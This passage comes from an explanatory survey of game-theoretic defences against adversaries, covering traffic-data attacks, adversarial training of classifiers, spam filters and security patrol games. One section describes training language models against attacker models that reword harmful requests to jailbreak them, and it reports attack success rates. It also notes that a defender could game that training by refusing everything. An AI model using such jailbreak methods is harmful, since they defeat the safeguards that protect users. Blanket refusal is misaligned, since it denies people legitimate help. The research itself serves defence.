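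If every learned response is within ε of the best one, the result is an ε-equilibrium. But deep reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee such a bound, so *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) calls its result an "empirical equilibrium". Its program stops when it finds no new attack and the value of the small game barely changes.

A weak search is dangerous because it looks just like convergence. If the attacker's oracle had missed method 3 in round 3 and the defender's had missed tuning 4, the program would have stopped and reported a value of 0.55, although an attacker who knew method 3 could cut detection to 0.45. The averaging attack was also a weak search, so it made mixtures of image classifiers look better than they were.

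### False traffic reports

Navigation apps estimate congestion from their users' phones. Researchers once dragged a cart of phones running Google Maps slowly along a street, and the app rerouted drivers around the apparent traffic jam. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2026) uses PSRO to train a detector for attacks of this kind.

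In the simulation, the attacker sees where every vehicle is and adds false delays to roads to maximize total travel time. The detector sees only current and recent reported travel times, and decides at each step whether to raise an alarm. A correct alarm ends the attack, and a false one gives the defender a fixed penalty. The program starts with no attack and no defence, then trains a new attacker and a new detector in each round.

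Eghtesad and colleagues treat the game as equivalent to a zero-sum one, on the grounds that the cost of false alarms depends only on the defender. This isn't quite right if the attacker can choose when to strike. In their model, an alarm is false when no attack is under way at that moment, so an attacker who waits could turn a correct alarm into a false one.

They compared their attacker with two simpler ones. One spreads false delays in proportion to the number of vehicles heading for each road, and the other adds random delays in one part of the network. The alternative detector learns the normal pattern of travel times and raises an alarm when the reports are too unlikely. The table shows how much the PSRO strategies outperformed the best alternative, and how far travel time rose above normal when the PSRO attacker faced the PSRO detector.

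| Road network | Junctions | Road segments | Attacker's advantage | Detector's advantage | Rise in travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small artificial** | 6 | 16 | 19% | 4% | 35% |
| **Larger artificial** | 20 | 55 | 11% | 34% | 24% |
| **Sioux Falls, South Dakota** | 24 | 76 | 22% | 14% | 38% |

The detector had never trained against the simpler attacks, so its success against them is encouraging. But beating a few alternatives doesn't establish an equilibrium, which requires that no alternative does better. Eghtesad and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't guaranteed to converge when best responses are approximate, but infer from their experiments that it does in practice. Training new attackers against the frozen detector, as researchers can do with GANs, would be a stronger test.

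### Why adversarial training can cycle

The double oracle method keeps every strategy it has found, whereas ordinary adversarial training keeps only the latest classifier and trains it on attacks against its current version. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves that such training can fail to converge even for a linear classifier in a game that has a pure equilibrium.

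Suppose one feature averages 0.2 in class + and −0.2 in class −, and the attacker can move it by up to 0.5. A classifier trained on unaltered data gives the feature a positive weight. The attacker then lowers it by 0.5 in class + and raises it by 0.5 in class −, so the averages become −0.3 and 0.3. A classifier trained on these inputs gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker reverses direction, the averages become 0.7 and −0.7, and the next classifier goes back to a positive weight, so the cycle repeats forever.

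In equilibrium, the classifier gives the feature no weight. The attacker can sustain this equilibrium by moving both averages to zero, which makes the feature useless. Balcan and colleagues show that all equilibria of their game have the same classifier, which ignores every feature the attacker can reverse in this way. Pinot and colleagues found no pure equilibrium because their game penalized the attacker for unnecessary moves, whereas here such moves carry no penalty.

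The proof assumes that the defender retrains the classifier fully in each round, but image classifiers usually learn in small steps, with a new attack after each one. In this example the weight would then hover near zero, because each attack would push it back only slightly. For linear classifiers, the defender can avoid the problem by putting the formula for the worst attack into the training objective, which leaves an ordinary minimization problem with no separate attacker.

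### Why averages can settle when the players don't

In the original two-tunings game, if each player always responds to the other's last move, both use each of their options half the time over a full cycle. The defender's equilibrium mixture is also half and half, but the attacker's is 5/12 and 7/12, so averaging the moves isn't enough to find the equilibrium.

Averages do converge if both players learn in a way that keeps their regret low, where regret is how much more a player would have earned per round by using the best single strategy throughout. Suppose the detector catches an average of 0.55 of attacks over many rounds and neither player's regret exceeds 0.01. Then no fixed tuning would have caught more than 0.56 against the attacker's average mixture, and no fixed attack method would have lowered detection below 0.54 against the defender's. The double oracle method gives the same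 kinds of bounds. Here they are 0.02 apart, so neither player can gain more than 0.02 by switching away from their average mixture.

Some learning rules guarantee that regret shrinks towards zero, for example by gradually shifting probability towards strategies that have done well. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) credits Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire with the result that the players' average strategies then converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Balcan and colleagues note that the latest strategies may still cycle, so a defender who relies on this result has to draw at random from the whole history of classifiers. Averaging the weights of neural networks into one network doesn't generally give the same predictions as drawing from them at random.

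### Learning a mixture of classifiers

Meunier and colleagues proved that approximate mixed equilibria exist for adversarial examples and proposed algorithms to find them. The first starts with a fixed set of L classifiers, each with equal probability. In each round it finds an attack on the current mixture, measures each classifier's loss under that attack, and moves probability from classifiers with higher loss to those with lower loss. In their example with inputs at −1, 0 and 1, when the mixture favours f₁, the attack targets f₁ and the algorithm shifts probability to f₂.

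After T rounds, the best mixture found so far has a risk no more than

2δ + 2M√L / √T

above the lowest possible. M is the largest possible loss and δ is the error in measuring the classifiers' losses under the best attack. With two classifiers and M = 1, bringing the second term down to 0.05 takes 3,200 rounds. The first term doesn't shrink with more rounds, and finding the best attack is usually NP-hard. A second algorithm replaces the single best attack with a weighted average over randomly sampled alterations, in which those that cause more loss count for more. This makes the objective smooth and easier to minimize, at the price of some error.

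Both algorithms only choose the probabilities. To train the classifiers as well, Meunier and colleagues alternate between updating the networks and updating the probabilities, but this version has no guarantee.

*Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm called FRAT (fully randomized adversarial training). In every round, FRAT takes a small step to reduce each network's loss on the current altered images. It then multiplies each network's probability by e^(−η′ × loss), where η′ sets the speed of learning, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. For example, if η′ is 1 and two networks with equal probabilities have losses of 0.4 and 0.6, their new probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. The attacker then draws new alterations at random, favouring those that cause the most loss to the average of all the defender's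 mixtures so far.

Xie and colleagues prove that an idealised, continuous-time version of their method approaches a mixed equilibrium at a rate of roughly 1/T. The program they ran differs from the version in the proof. The proof requires the initial mixture to cover every possible setting of the network and assumes that individual networks barely change, so nearly all the learning comes from changing the probabilities. The experiments used two to four networks, which had to change in order to learn. The attacker also responded only to the latest mixture instead of the average.

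They tested accuracy on unaltered images and under the stronger of two attacks:

| Method | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adversarial training, one network** | 80.6% | 47.6% | 54.1% | 23.2% |
| **Boosted adversarial training, two networks** | 80.6% | 45.0% | 52.5% | 22.5% |
| **Meunier and colleagues, four networks** | 79.2% | 47.3% | 54.2% | 24.2% |
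| **FRAT, four networks** | 81.6% | 49.4% | 55.6% | 25.5% |

On CIFAR-10, FRAT beat a single network by 1.8 percentage points under attack, but each training step took more than four times as long. The tests didn't include Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, which had eliminated a larger apparent gain from mixing.

### Language models that train against each other

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers reword those requests to get an answer anyway. Since 2025, several groups have trained an attacking model and a defending model together. The attacker rewrites a request, the defender responds, and a third model judges the result. Most of the groups also include harmless requests, because a defender trained only on harmful ones could win by refusing everything.

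Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use a single model as both attacker and defender. They prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to any prompt is safe according to the judge. The defender can always refuse, which scores zero, so its equilibrium payoff can't be negative. But if some prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would switch to it and make the defender's payoff negative.

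Liu and colleagues' training doesn't appear to have reached an exact equilibrium, which they concede is hard to achieve in practice. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the training cut the success rate of PAIR, an attack that repeatedly rewords a prompt, from 21.8% to 10.8%. At an exact equilibrium the rate would be zero, unless the judges used in training and testing gave different verdicts.

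In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) use separate models for the attacker and defender, and a stricter kind of equilibrium in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. They prove that every answer such a defender might give is safe. This follows almost directly from the definition, because a best response must score at least as well as a refusal. The proof doesn't depend on the attacker, but the attacker matters in training because the defender can't be trained on every prompt, and a good attacker finds the ones it still handles badly. They call computing the exact equilibrium generally intractable, and instead train each model in turn while the other stays fixed.

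Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that the game shouldn't be zero-sum, because the attacker could win a zero-sum game by making the defender produce gibberish. They instead reward the attacker for getting the defender to comply with harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. They show that an idealised version, in which the models can choose any probabilities for their outputs, has a unique equilibrium. But they write the defender's solution as if it could depend on the original request and on whether that request was harmful, although the defender they trained sees only the rewritten prompt.

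On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, their training cut the success rate of prepared attacks on a model with 7 billion parameters from 31.6% to 4.7%. Training against a fixed attacker cut it to 5.1%, but on another test, WildJailbreak, attacks succeeded 16.6% of the time, compared with 8.5% under their training. Generating the training examples with moving averages of the models' weights helped more. Without averaging, attacks succeeded 19.9% of the time on HarmBench and 49.5% on WildJailbreak. Averaging steadies the training but doesn't produce the mixture of past strategies that the convergence theorem requires.

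*Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) trains a prompt generator against a classifier that screens for harmful inputs, and proves that an idealised version of the updates converges linearly with a suitable setting. This means the distance from equilibrium shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. The proof assumes that each player can freely adjust a probability distribution over its choices, but real training can only adjust a network's weights.

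Liu et al. and Paulus et al. measure how often attacks succeed, not how far the models are from equilibrium. A high success rate can reveal a weakness, but a low one may only mean that the attack was poor or of a kind familiar to the model. Against the model trained by Paulus et al., PAIR succeeded 7.2% of the time, while GCG, which adds unreadable strings of characters, succeeded 25.3% of the time. Their attacker had learned to write only readable prompts, so even an exact equilibrium of their game would not have protected the defender against GCG.

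## What if the opponent is not rational or the payoffs are unknown?

Even an exact equilibrium is only as useful as the game's assumptions about the attacker. An equilibrium strategy assumes that the opponent plays optimally, which Dalvi and colleagues call "highly unrealistic" for spammers. They add that when the opponent doesn't play optimally, "standard game theory gives no guidance on how to play".

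### When an attacker's mistakes help the defender

In a zero-sum game, a defender who plays an equilibrium mixed strategy can expect at least the equilibrium payoff against any opponent, so an attacker's mistakes can't hurt the defender. Dritsoula and colleagues argued this for their classifier.

Equilibrium is a poor prediction of how irrational opponents will play, and a player who follows the equilibrium strategy misses the chance to exploit them. In the experiment that Osborne and Rubinstein report, people in the first role could have won 0.82 on average by always choosing B, instead of the 0.67 that the equilibrium mix guaranteed.

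Outside zero-sum games, the guarantee can fail, as it did when a malicious app caused more damage than it earned. In the two-tunings game, suppose the attacker still cares only about getting through, but method 2 now does five times as much damage as method 1. These are the defender's average losses:

| | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Tuned to 1** | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| **Tuned to 2** | 0.8 | 1.0 |

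The attacker's payoffs haven't changed, so the defender still mixes evenly in equilibrium. The attacker now uses method 1 about 78% of the time, and the defender loses 0.84 on average. But if the attacker always used method 2, which gets through just as often, a defender who mixed evenly would lose 2.25. A defender who always used tuning 2 would never lose more than 1. The equilibrium strategy is therefore not the safest one here, as it would be in a zero-sum game.

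### When the defender can only guess the payoffs

That calculation also assumed that the defender knows what each method is worth to the attacker. Dalvi and colleagues concede that players are unlikely to know each other's payoffs in practice, though they think each side can usually make a rough guess. A Bayesian game allows for some uncertainty about payoffs, but it assumes that both sides share the same prior probabilities for them.

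Adversarial risk analysis drops the shared knowledge and advises only one side. The defender treats the attacker's choice as a random event, estimates its probabilities by modelling the attacker's decision with uncertain payoffs and beliefs, and then chooses the best response. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, apply this to Dalvi and colleagues' spam problem. Their filter works as follows:

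1. Train an ordinary classifier on unaltered mail, to estimate how likely each email is among spam and among ordinary mail.
2. When an email x′ arrives, list every email x that a spammer could have turned into it, including x′ itself.
3. For each x, estimate a(x, x′), the probability that a spammer who started with x would send x′.
4. Add up a(x, x′) · P(x | spam) over the list, and flag x′ if the total is large enough compared with the probability of x′ among ordinary mail.

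For step 3, the defender imagines the spammer's decision. If the spammer thinks the filter will flag an altered email with probability P, sending it is worth

P · u(flagged) + (1 − P) · u(passed),

where both payoffs allow for the cost of the alteration. The defender doesn't know P or the payoffs, so the program draws 1,000 random versions of them, finds the best alteration in each, and counts how often it is x′.

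In Dalvi and colleagues' filter, a(x, x′) is always 0 or 1. In the earlier example, two spam emails with probabilities 0.02 and 0.01 were certain to become x′. If the defender thinks the first would become x′ only 60% of the time and the second only 30%, the total falls from 0.031 to 0.001 + 0.012 + 0.003 = 0.016, and the odds that x′ is spam fall from 7.75 to 4. A filter that requires odds of at least 5.5 to block an email would let x′ through.

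The hardest quantity to estimate is P, the spammer's belief about the filter, because it depends on what the spammer thinks the defender expects, which depends on what the defender thinks the spammer thinks, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues stop after one step, centring P on the defender's own probability that the altered email is spam and choosing how widely P may vary around it.

They tested the filter on Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails of which 1,813 are spam. The simulated spammer could add one word, and knew how likely the filter was to flag each version. Naive Bayes classified 76.1% of the emails correctly and missed half the spam. The new filter classified 91.9% correctly, missed 17.7% of the spam and wrongly flagged 1.9% of ordinary mail. (The paper prints a false positive rate of 68% for naive Bayes, but only 6.8% fits the accuracy it reports.)

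With up to two added words, and a faster version of the filter that examines only a sample of the possible originals, the results on three collections were:

| Collection | Naive Bayes: accuracy | Naive Bayes: spam missed | New filter: accuracy | New filter: spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spambase** | 72.4% | 60.1% | 90.4% | 18.7% |
| **Enron** | 53.4% | 100% | 82.4% | 30.5% |
| **Ling-Spam** | 80.0% | 100% | 95.8% | 5.7% |

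On Spambase, the new filter did better on altered mail than naive Bayes did on unaltered mail. This is partly because the new filter, like Dalvi and colleagues', is designed for spammers who disguise their emails, so it flags fewer legitimate emails by mistake. Both filters share a weakness against a spammer who disguises nothing.

Naveiro and colleagues also compared their filter with one that treats P as common knowledge and fixes it at a single assumed value. When the spammer's real belief was close to that value, the two filters did about equally well, except that the new filter did worse when it allowed for too much uncertainty. When the spammer's belief was further off, the new filter was more accurate, and its accuracy stayed above 87% throughout. This supports their case, but the test was fairly easy because the spammer's beliefs varied around the value the defender had assumed, and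 the spammer still chose the best alteration given those beliefs.

A defender who can't assign probabilities to an attacker's payoffs can plan for the worst case within a range of possible payoffs. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2017) develops this approach for games with several moves and for opponents who look only a limited number of moves ahead.

### How people choose targets

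Real people often fail to choose their best option even when they know what they want. Quantal response is a model in which people choose better options more often, but not always. The probability of choosing option i is

q_i = e^(λU_i) / Σ e^(λU_k),

where U_i is the expected payoff from option i and the sum runs over all the options. The parameter λ measures how precisely people choose. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and as λ grows they approach a best response. If λ is 0.55 and one of two options is worth a point more than the other, people choose it 63% of the time. If it is worth three points more, they choose it 84% of the time.

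In 1995 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey used this rule to define quantal response equilibrium, in which every player chooses imprecisely. Security researchers usually apply the rule only to the attacker, since the defender can use a computer to choose a strategy.

Imprecise choices do the most harm when the defender relies on a near tie. Suppose that in the game with unequal damage the attacker can see the defender's probabilities. A defender who uses tuning 1 just under half the time makes method 1 very slightly better for the attacker, and expects to lose only about 0.45. But a careless attacker will hardly notice the difference and will use method 2 nearly half the time. These are the defender's losses (payoffs here run only from 0 to 1, so a λ of 5 still means fairly imprecise choices):

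| Use of tuning 1 | Precise attacker | Quantal response, λ = 5 | Always method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Just under 50%** | 0.45 | 1.35 | 2.25 |
| **14%** | 0.70 | 0.77 | 1.35 |
| **Never** | 0.80 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The defender does best against the quantal-response attacker by using tuning 1 with probability 0.14. This raises the defender's loss by 0.25 if the attacker turns out to be precise, and lowers it by 0.58 if not. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) describes planning for quantal response as insurance against a wrong model of the attacker.

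Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) studied this problem with human players in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*. In their game, three pirates guard eight doors, which represent the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport, and the player tries to steal treasure from behind one door. Depending on the game, players saw zero, five or 20 earlier guard placements, or the exact probabilities of the placements. In total, 218 people played 2,960 games, with 15 cents at stake for each point.

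The airport's own method of placing the guards assumes that attackers choose perfectly and break ties in the defender's favour. A new method, COBRA, assumes that players may choose any door within 2.5 points of the best, and that their estimates of the guards' probabilities lean towards equal chances. With one set of rewards, and players who knew the exact probabilities, the airport's method predicted a payoff of 0.39 for the guards, but they got −2.19. Only one player in eight chose a door as good for the guards as the method had predicted. A maximin schedule, which maximises the guards' worst-case payoff, guaranteed them at least −1.63. With a version of COBRA, they got −0.33.

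That version assumed that players misjudged the probabilities even though they had the exact figures, and Pita and colleagues had expected it to do badly. They had also designed three of their four sets of rewards so that small mistakes by the attacker would hurt the guards. In one of these three, the airport's method did significantly better than COBRA's original settings when players knew the probabilities. COBRA's allowance for careless choices made no difference in the fourth set, which was zero-sum, as the theory predicts.

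COBRA's cut-off can also leave a target exposed. In one game, a gate offered the attacker 1 point for success and −10 for capture, so COBRA left it almost unguarded. About 10% of players attacked it anyway, and the defender lost 6 points each time they succeeded. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) describe this case in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* and replace the cut-off with quantal response, which gives every target some chance of attack. They estimated λ at 0.55 from one group of online players, then tested the resulting schedules on others, with at least 80 people playing each game. The schedule built for λ = 0.55 did significantly better than maximin in all seven sets of rewards, better than the perfect-rationality schedule in six, and better than COBRA in five. Maximin usually had the best worst-case result but a lower average.

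Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed MATCH, a method that does not model how the attacker makes decisions. It plans for the attacker's best response but limits the defender's loss if the attacker chooses badly. That loss can be at most a chosen multiple of what the attacker gives up. If the multiple is 1, for example, and the attacker gives up 2 points, the defender loses at most 2. MATCH beat quantal response in tests with over 100 sets of rewards.

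*Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2013) revised the quantal response model, which then again outperformed MATCH. The revised model assumes that people judge each target by a weighted sum of its reward, its penalty and the chance of meeting a guard, rather than by its expected payoff. With the weights fitted to 33 players, raising that chance by ten percentage points deterred people about as much as removing 2.7 points of reward. Schedules based on this model did significantly better than MATCH in 13 of 22 sets of rewards, and significantly worse in one.

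Nguyen and colleagues also recruited 27 current and former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit. These experts had a λ of 0.91, compared with 0.77 for online workers, which means that they would choose the better of two options a point apart 71% of the time, while online workers would do so 68% of the time. Against the experts, the new schedule did better than the perfect-rationality schedule in all 22 sets of rewards, and significantly better in 19. Its advantage over MATCH shrank to six significant wins and three losses.

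The new model is still far from exact. In a separate test on 100 sets of rewards, its predictions were statistically consistent with people's choices in 51%, compared with 8% for standard quantal response. The stakes were small, and Yang and colleagues' players learned whether they had succeeded only after their last game. These experiments show that people, including trained ones, make mistakes in an unfamiliar game. They are weaker evidence about an attacker who has spent months learning how a particular detector behaves.

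Defenders have also used quantal response outside the laboratory. An and Tambe (2012) report that the US Coast Guard has used it to randomise patrols since April 2011, first in the port of Boston and later in New York.

### More than one equilibrium

Even perfectly rational players with known payoffs may be hard to predict. Barni and Tondi find the practical meaning of a Nash equilibrium difficult to grasp, because nothing guarantees that the players will reach one, particularly when the game has several. If both (B, B) and (C, C) are equilibria, one player may choose B while the other chooses C.

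If a zero-sum game has more than one equilibrium, that is a problem for someone trying to predict the attack but not for the defender, because the equilibria are interchangeable. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that equilibria are also interchangeable in security games, many of which are nonzero-sum. In other nonzero-sum games, they may not be.

### Attacks that nobody listed

The guarantee covers only the attacks in the model. Suppose attackers of the two-tunings detector discover a third method, which either tuning catches with probability 0.1. An attacker who always uses it is caught with probability 0.1 however the defender mixes the two tunings, so the value of the game falls from 0.55 to 0.1. Improving a tuning against method 1 would not raise that value.

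The defender needs a new option. Suppose a third tuning catches method 3 with probability 0.8 and the older methods with probability 0.2. In the new equilibrium, the defender uses the third tuning 3/7 of the time and each of the other two 2/7 of the time. The value recovers to 0.40 but doesn't return to 0.55, because the defender now has three methods to guard against.

The calculation doesn't reveal the problem before someone discovers method 3. If a fifth of attackers learn of it while the defender keeps to the even mix, detection falls to 0.46, and it keeps falling as more attackers do. (The 0.55 was also a rate per attempt, so an attacker who can retry is more likely to evade detection at least once.) This objection counts against using equilibrium to design a defense as much as against using it to predict behavior.

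A defender can allow for any amount of uncertainty about which listed attack will come and still be unprepared for an unlisted one. Changing the model of how the attacker chooses doesn't solve this problem. Naveiro and colleagues' filter covers only spammers who add one or two words, and quantal response divides its probabilities among the listed targets.

### A guarantee or a forecast?

Defenders who prefer equilibrium strategies can argue that attackers may change their behaviour in response to any defence based on a forecast of it. If past data suggest that 60% of attacks will use method 1, the best response is to use tuning 1 every time, which would catch 66% of all attacks. Once attackers notice, they all switch to method 2 and detection drops to 30%. The even mix of tunings gives them no reason to switch and requires no data about past attacks.

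Those who prefer forecasts can reply that most detection problems aren't zero-sum, and that outside zero-sum games, choosing an equilibrium strategy also means forecasting that the attacker will play theirs. A defender who wants a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker does has to use maximin in those games, and Yang and colleagues' players did more damage on average against maximin than against a strategy based on the fitted model. Banks and spam filter operators also see enough attacks to learn how attackers behave.

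The defender can combine the two approaches by choosing the best response to the forecast among the strategies whose worst case is still tolerable. If it insists on catching at least 0.50 of attacks in the worst case, it can use tuning 1 up to 60% of the time. At 60%, it catches about 0.57 if the forecast is right, compared with 0.55 for the even mix. How much to risk depends on how quickly the defender would notice a wrong forecast. An email provider might see the error in the day's complaints and retrain the filter, but an airport might not find out until after an attack.
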